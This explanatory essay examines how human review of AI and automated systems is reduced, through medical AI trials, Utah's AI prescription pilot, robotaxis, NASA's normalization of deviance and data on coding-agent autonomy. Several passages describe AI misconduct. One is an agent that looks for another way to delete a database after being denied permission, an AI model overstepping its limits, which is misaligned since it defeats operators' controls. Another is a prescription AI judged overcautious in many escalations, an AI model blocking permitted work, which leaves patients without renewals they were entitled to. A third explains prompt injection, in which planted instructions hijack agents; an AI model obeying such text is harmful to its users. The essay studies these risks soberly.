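The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists still read mammograms that scored 10, but only one read those that scored 1 to 9, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

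The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening. A higher number can partly reflect the detection of slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, whereas an interval cancer may be one that the readers missed.

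HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, which met the trial's test of non-inferiority. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline corresponds to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading was no worse by the trial's standard, but not the claim that it prevented interval cancers.

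Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening in the AI group caught a significantly larger share of cancers than double reading, which caught 73.8%, and both had a specificity of 98.5%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In earlier analyses, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without increasing false positives and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

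MASAI tested how screening performs when radiologists can see the AI's scores, which a silent trial cannot do. If the remaining radiologists relaxed when they saw a low score, as experiments on automation bias would suggest, any cancers they missed are already included in the 1.55 figure. A hospital with similar software and similar women has about as good a reason to remove one of two readers as medicine can offer. But AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so the case for removing a reader depends heavily on a single trial.

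### Clearing images with no radiologist

Having AI read mammograms without any radiologist is a bigger step. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women (Dembrower et al., 2023), AI and two radiologists each examined every mammogram separately. Flags from the AI alone led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. However, no woman depended on the AI alone, because the radiologists read every image and discussed the flagged cases before deciding whom to recall. The comparison also counted only cancers found through screening, so it left out any tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

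Plesner and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals to estimate what would happen if AI reported normal ones without a radiologist. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. At that sensitivity, it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, about 8% of all the X-rays. Ten of the 130 X-rays it would have cleared were abnormal. The study was retrospective, so again no human step was removed from any patient's care.

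Both studies suggest that AI could clear some images safely, but neither provides the kind of evidence that MASAI does. Researchers would need to let the software clear patients without a radiologist, then follow those patients long enough to find any missed disease. The potential reduction in reading work also looks smaller, at least for chest X-rays. MASAI cut reading work by 44% with at least one radiologist still reading every image.

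### A sepsis model in wide use before independent testing

Few medical AI products go through trials like these. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of hospitals using an AI system before they had enough evidence that it worked. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering more than 38,000 hospitalizations. According to the summary in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with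 sepsis and still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

The model was formally advisory, and doctors and nurses were still supposed to look for sepsis themselves. If they did so as carefully as before, the cases it missed did no harm, and the main harm was the time spent on false alarms. If they took the absence of an alert as reassurance, the two-thirds of sepsis patients the model missed would have received less attention than before. Wong and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show which happened, and a hospital could not have known without tracking how its staff responded.

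Epic replied that the researchers had not done the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. This was partly fair, since hospitals can choose the score at which an alert appears. But the AUROC does not depend on that threshold. Moving it would have traded missed cases for false alarms without making the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Retraining can improve the ranking, and in 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later evaluated the original model and found that it did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that a doctor was already worried, such as a test order, so a model like this can look accurate on old records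 without giving staff new information.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", where nobody has clear practical responsibility for validating or correcting a clinical AI system. Epic's reply illustrates the problem. If the vendor expects each hospital to tune the model and the hospital assumes that the vendor has already tested it, the model may not be properly tested before it is used on patients.

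### Oversight after launch

Hospitals often involve clinicians heavily before launch and much less afterwards. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had consulted doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight.

This evidence does not fully support Yesil's headline. A hospital may have a mechanism that its study does not report, and Yesil does not name the review or explain what it counted as formal. Twelve is also a small number, so even if the 12 were a random sample and none of the hospitals had a mechanism, up to 22% of deployments could still have one, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

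El Arab and colleagues' review describes some exceptions. One team tracked technical failures and user feedback after launch, changed how images reached the software and eventually replaced a model. In another example, consultants gave cases a second reading and investigated why diagnoses were missed. But the review found few studies of live monitoring, and most of the evidence came from wealthy countries and from radiology.

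Hospitals may mostly finish the paperwork that others require before launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two NHS deployments. When the systems went live, data protection and procurement were relatively complete, but local testing, staff preparation and rules for when to stop were less so. Two deployments cannot represent a whole health service, but missing stop rules are an especially serious gap when promoting a system, because without them nobody has decided what would justify demoting it.

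### Using a trial's result at another hospital

Most hospitals will never run their own randomized trial, so they have to decide how much to rely on trials run elsewhere. A trial supports the particular change it tested, from one arrangement of people and software to another. MASAI compared two radiologists with an arrangement that usually had one. In the United States, a single radiologist reads most mammograms, so there is often no second reader to remove, and MASAI does not support removing the only one.

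The patients and equipment have to be similar too. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* warns against assuming that evidence from one institution will transfer unchanged to another. The obstacles can be ordinary, as with the German eye patients and the Toronto image files. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the 2018 trial. In that trial, ordinary clinic staff took the photographs, and specialists judged the same eyes from better photographs.

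Software updates are a harder problem because good outcome evidence takes a long time to collect. Researchers have to wait up to two years after a mammogram to count interval cancers, and the vendor may have released several updates by the time they publish. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that each update have its own test criteria and approval, with a way to go back to the old version. It also recommends local testing wherever patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from those in development.

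A short silent trial can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether an eye-screening system still finds 87% of disease with the clinic's own camera and staff. If about a quarter of its patients have the disease, as in the 2018 trial, 170 patients would include about 40 cases. Finding 35 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 96%. That is enough to expose a collapse like the one in Toronto, where the model flagged everyone. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 87% to 80%, the clinic would need about 160 cases, or nearly 700 patients. It would need another sample of that size after any update that might have changed the system's accuracy.

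## Pilots that withdraw human review in stages

A *staged pilot*, unlike a randomized trial, reduces human review in steps while the system is in use. At first, people approve every case. Later, they review cases after the system has acted, and eventually they review only a sample. Before each step, the system should meet a requirement, such as a minimum rate of agreement with its reviewers. Utah is using this method with an AI system that renews prescriptions, and robotaxi companies have used it to remove the human driver from the car.

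### An AI that renews prescriptions

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Renewals account for about 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state hoped that faster renewals would reduce missed doses and hospital visits.

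Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reported that patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or its label, and pay a $4 fee. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners, diabetes drugs and antidepressants.

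The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for letting software authorize renewals. It also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal they left to the AI. Patients can still sue. The office tells the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the waiver for physicians.

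### Three phases and a gate that moved

| Phase in the signed agreement | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In phase one, a human confirms each action before the system takes it. Phase two crosses Liu and Liu's delegation boundary because a patient can collect the medicine before any physician has read the case.

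Other accounts describe the phases differently. The law firm Hooper Lundy's briefing, *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, put the first gate at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case until phase three. The state has also changed the first gate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each medication group advances separately after 250 of its own.

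Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test somewhat, because several renewals for one person are not independent cases. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription. But counting each drug group separately strengthens the test much more, since 250 renewals spread across 190 drugs might include only a handful of blood thinners. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

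The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark. A system that handled 250 patients with 70% agreement would have met the only numerical condition. The state must still approve the move to phase two, so how strict that decision is depends on what its officials consider good enough at the time.

### The first five months

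In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate to 97%.

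The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Reviewers thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of those escalations. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approves | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
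| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's 97% figure looks better partly because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second reviewers would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals if they had reread those too.

The 91% figure also has problems. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were responding to the system's recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. They also judged each renewal using the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug and the system did not find it, the physician could miss it too, and the case would count as agreement. Doctronic could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting unsafe renewals among the real ones, but the agreement's terms do not require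 this. The sample was also small. Even if physicians had reviewed 250 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would have a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 94%.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, gives a more favourable comparison, in which physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. Some disagreement is normal in medicine, so the state could not reasonably demand 100% agreement.

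These results support continuing phase one but give little reason to start phase two. In phase one, physicians questioned 65 of every 1,000 requests and could hold them up before the medicine reached the patient. In phase two, all 65 renewals would go out before review, including the 22 that neither physician approved, and some patients would have started taking the medicine by the time anyone objected.

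In phase three, reviewers would see even fewer of these cases. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 3% are questionable. A 5–10% sample would contain, on average, 1.5 to 3 of the 30 questionable renewals. Over many months, that could help the state estimate the error rate, but it would protect very few of the affected patients.

### Tuning the system after the count

Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. But the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, TechTarget reported.

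Tuning would change the system that physicians had tested. A looser threshold meant to let through the 87 overly cautious escalations per 1,000 requests would probably also let through some of the 193 appropriate ones. If it let through a tenth of those, questionable renewals would rise from 22 to about 41, or from 3% to 5% of all renewals. The agreement anticipates regular updates but does not require the count to restart after one, so Doctronic could qualify for promotion with a cautious version and then loosen the threshold.

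The company also has a financial reason to escalate fewer cases. Its agreement with the state lists a price of $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. At $4 per renewal, the company would probably struggle to keep paying physicians to read every case.

### The medical board's call to suspend

In a letter on April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because the patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects, or be on a drug that no longer works well.

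An earlier critique, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarized a March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, said there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plan for independent evaluation. It also warned that patients might lose useful contact with their doctors, who use expiring prescriptions to bring them in for check-ups. Before launch, Doctronic had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that both of its chief executives co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

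The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still approved every renewal. It also noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. The response was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not settle whether the state should ever let the system reach phase two, the board's larger concern.

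That question partly depends on how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, and noted that ordinary renewals often get limited individual review. If a busy clinic approves most requests after a glance, the AI's longer list of questions could be an improvement. The pilot can't confirm this because it has no comparison group of patients with ordinary renewals.

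The state responded to some of the criticism by starting an independent review of Doctronic's data, setting up a working group with the board, tightening the requirements on health records and removing two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats). About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a hostile user might exploit. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of patient benefit for later phases. On that schedule, Utah would have to promote the system before learning whether it helps patients.

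By July, news coverage described the pilot as further along than it was. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Utah had authorized that in principle, and the FDA had signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, with no automatic renewal. According to the state's current description of the pilots, Doctronic's phase two still needs approval.

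### Newer pilots with numbers at the gate

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care without prior human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

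The newer agreements set stricter conditions for advancing to the next stage. For Legion Health, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medication, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla Health's acne system can choose a treatment as well as renew one, and two independent physicians must approve each prescription in its first stage. To advance, the system must reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it.

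Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first gate whether the state used the 91% figure or the 97% figure. They would have passed Nolla's only with the 97% figure. The pilots may define agreement differently, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates why a regulator should choose the measure before seeing the results. Numerical gates also let some weak systems through. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of scoring above 98% on 250 cases.

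The acne and physical therapy pilots also have a rule for demoting the AI system. A severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure pauses the system's autonomous functions and returns every case to a physician. Doctronic's agreement lets the state cancel the pilot at any time but has no rule that automatically restores physician review.

Utah may struggle to give every pilot this much attention. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and the office that reviews them must by law foster innovation as well as protect the public.

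### Taking the driver out of the taxi

California uses two sets of permits to remove the human driver from self-driving cars in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company can therefore be allowed to run empty driverless cars but not to sell rides in them.

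For years, these steps had no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. That is about 3% of the mileage Kalra and Paddock say is needed to show that cars match the human crash rate. By the rule of three, cars that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as one every 17,000 miles. The requirement would screen out companies that had barely tested their cars, but it could not show that the other companies' cars were safe.

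As with the triage nurse, a clean record may be due to the safety driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, examined this in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver. Whenever a driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done alone. They counted 18 real contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and 29 more in the simulations. If the simulations were right, drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts, a far higher catch rate than the testers achieved in Anthropic's study. The simulations also gave Waymo an estimate of how many more contacts to expect without safety drivers.

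Waymo then withdrew people gradually in each city. The first riders in its driverless cars were employees, followed by invited members of the public and then anyone. In 2025 the company published the criteria it uses to approve each new software release, which include predicted crash risk, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic rules. It did not publish the numerical targets. Reviewing every release still addresses a weakness in Utah's original agreement, which allowed an updated system to rely on the old version's record.

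By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is strong evidence on injuries, though Waymo produced the comparison itself. The evidence on deaths is weaker because the cars had driven less than half the distance that Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

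### Problems that appeared after the driver left

Some failures appeared only after Waymo had a large driverless fleet. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Several happened after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall in December. No children were injured, so the cases barely affected crash statistics, but parents would reasonably want to know about them.

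On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Waymo had taken people out of the cars but still depended on remote staff, and a small test fleet would never have generated enough requests to overwhelm those staff. A randomized trial of individual journeys would probably have missed the problem too, because it arose from many cars sending requests at the same time.

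Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the clearest example of a demotion. In August 2023, the utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. The cars had repeatedly gotten in the way of the city's firefighters. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person in the driver's seat would probably have realized that she was under the car.

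On October 24, 75 days after the commission's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the staged system let the DMV return the company to an earlier stage. But the DMV had to rely heavily on Cruise's account of what had happened. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

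### When a date replaces the gate

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, eventually predicted that these safety monitors would be gone from much of Austin by the end of 2025. Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in a few cars on January 22, 2026, while most of the fleet still had monitors.

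Tesla sensibly started with a few cars and missed its deadline by only three weeks, but it had published no crash rate or other standard that the cars had to meet first. Outsiders could therefore check whether the company had kept to Musk's timetable, but not whether the cars were ready. A public deadline also puts pressure on a company not to delay, since investors may take an extra month of testing as a sign that the technology doesn't work.

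Tesla kept a human in its cars in California but removed the human in Texas because the states' rules differed. In early 2026, Tesla had only the first of the California DMV's three permits, so its service around San Francisco still had a person behind the wheel. Texas had no comparable series of permits when the Austin service began.

Utah's pilot also has a deadline, since its agreement allowed 12 months for all three phases. The measurements of benefit come late, so the state has a reason to move the system on if it wants results to show its legislature. Doctronic has a reason too, because each step saves physicians' time. So far, these pressures have not made the first gate a formality. The state kept the system in phase one for much longer than a count of 250 patients might suggest, and when it changed the gate, it required more reviewed cases.

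## How autonomy grows without a decision

Utah officials must approve each phase of the prescription pilot, so there is a record of when the AI gains authority and who agreed to it. Many promotions leave no such record. People check a little less each month, or approve a whole category of actions once to save time, and eventually the system acts alone. The best-known account of how a careful organization can drift like this comes from the space shuttle programme.

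### The O-rings on the space shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

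The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find in the archives that managers had broken the rules, but she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996), she traced the disaster to years of earlier decisions and called the process the normalization of deviance.

Each round followed the same steps. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage that the design did not allow for. They recorded it as a possible danger, studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and came back. At the next review, they compared any new damage with the amount they had last accepted, not with the original design.

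The original design allowed no erosion of the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with deeper damage, so the engineers came to treat erosion within this margin as normal. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the erosion was a sign of something wrong with the joint and that it made no sense to calculate a safety margin from it.

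NASA was confident partly because all 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%.

Vaughan did not think anyone had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers and managers believed their analysis, and Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment", according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would have found little to report. Knowing about the problem did not stop NASA from repeating it. NASA came to accept that foam insulation fell off the fuel tank during launch, and in 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

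### From O-rings to AI agents

The same thing could happen with the triage tool. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid the tool to put a patient with chest pain in category 4 or 5. In March it does, a nurse notices, and the patient is fine. The safety committee reviews the case, decides that the nurses are an adequate safeguard, and closes it. By autumn there are two such cases a month, and the committee investigates only if there are three. A series of reviews that each seemed reasonable has raised the acceptable number from zero to two a month.

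Vaughan's account applies here because the hospital had a standard, staff noticed departures from it, and each accepted departure became the baseline for judging the next. For it to apply, the departures must also carry a real risk that the run of good outcomes cannot rule out. If the hospital had tested the tool properly and found the old rule too strict, relaxing it would be learning from evidence.

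In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are repeating NASA's mistake with AI agents. He starts from the security rule that other software should check a language model's output before it can have any effect, because that output is unreliable. One danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. Researchers keep demonstrating such attacks, but companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions on unchecked output. Since this usually works, Rehberger argues, companies mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security, and temporary shortcuts become standard practice.

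Because AI agents face attackers, their clean records are even less informative than NASA's were. Handling 10,000 ordinary emails reveals little about how an agent will respond to the first one written to hijack it. Willison (2025) endorsed the essay in a post of the same name, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss that made headlines.

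Rehberger argues from examples and does not measure how much any company's checks have declined. The comparison with NASA is also imperfect. Rehberger points out that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. A vendor that gives this warning knows about the risk and may have decided that the sales are worth it, which is closer to the deliberate gamble Vaughan had expected to find at NASA. The theory better fits customers who saw the warning a year ago, had no trouble, and no longer think about it.

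### Amazon's argument against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, applies the same idea to the people who approve an agent's actions. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine says that people asked to make these decisions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compares them to emergency department staff, who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

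NASA's engineers studied the damaged rings and concluded that the damage was acceptable, whereas a nurse who no longer reacts to an alarm has not reasoned about it. Fewer false alarms would probably help the nurse, but NASA needed someone to compare the damage with the original design. Brandwine gave no measurements in the interview, although Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

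Amazon's alternative is to make a person responsible for everything an agent does, even when nobody approves each step. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that each agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and for whom. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which the system narrows for each task. These limits are not foolproof. Brandwine said that an agent fixated on deleting a database may look for another way to do it when told it lacks permission.

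Brandwine would still use human approval where it is absolutely necessary, and Amazon has sometimes added more of it. After a series of outages that internal documents linked partly to AI-assisted changes, the company had senior engineers do extra reviews of such changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. The new reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument because each covers a single change rather than a stream of prompts.

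### What users do with their own controls

Usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show users promoting the agent on their own, in many small steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covered a period when the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The increase was gradual, so managers had no obvious point at which to step in.

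Some of the increase may reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The agent's longest runs also got longer. Anthropic measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the length that only one run in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

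Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise difficult work less than easy work. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

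In August, Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. That is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them to someone else. A user who is tired of approving test scripts might create such a rule without realizing how much it allows.

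At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. This is automation creep, in which an agent can end up with nearly unlimited permission through choices that each saved its user a few seconds.

Anthropic's new default, auto mode, suspends the broadest standing permission rules while it is on, so switching to it gave the agent less autonomy if the user had been bypassing every check. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

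The 97% approval rate for individual prompts is weaker evidence of careless review, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't measure how many dangerous prompts users catch.

### A survey from a company that sells controls

Data on whole organizations are less reliable. JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), a July press release, reported that the share of organizations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions had fallen from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing full autonomy without human review had risen from 11% to 26%. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on JumpCloud's blog, reported that the most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action.

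JumpCloud sells software that manages access to company systems, including a product for controlling AI agents. In May, it said its earlier research "shows the need for" that product. The July release was headlined "Most Organizations Have Abandoned Human AI Oversight", but by its own figures 60% of organizations had not required prior review six months earlier, so most could not have abandoned that review since then.

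The fall may reflect new adopters rather than drift. Suppose 100 organizations used agents in January and 40 of them required review. If 60 more started using agents by July and none required review, the share would drop to 25% even though no organization had relaxed its rules. New adopters that never required review could still be taking a serious risk, but they would need a different remedy from organizations whose reviews had lapsed. JumpCloud would have to survey the same organizations each time to tell the two groups apart.

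### Earned trust or drift

Less checking can also be a sensible response to experience. A manager doesn't read every email a reliable employee sends, and a developer who has watched an agent complete hundreds of tasks knows more about it than a beginner does. In Anthropic's February study, experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users let the agent work while monitoring it, and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

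Claude also asks for help, which makes constant supervision less necessary. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. However, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude might not ask at the right moments, which would make these requests less reassuring.

The higher interruption rate has other possible explanations. New users who approve each action can reject it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. And many interruptions had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

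In its February report, Anthropic stressed that experienced users monitor actively, while in its August report it suggested that many users approve prompts reflexively. Both may be true of different users, or of the same users at different times. But both accounts support asking for fewer approvals, which makes Anthropic's product more convenient.

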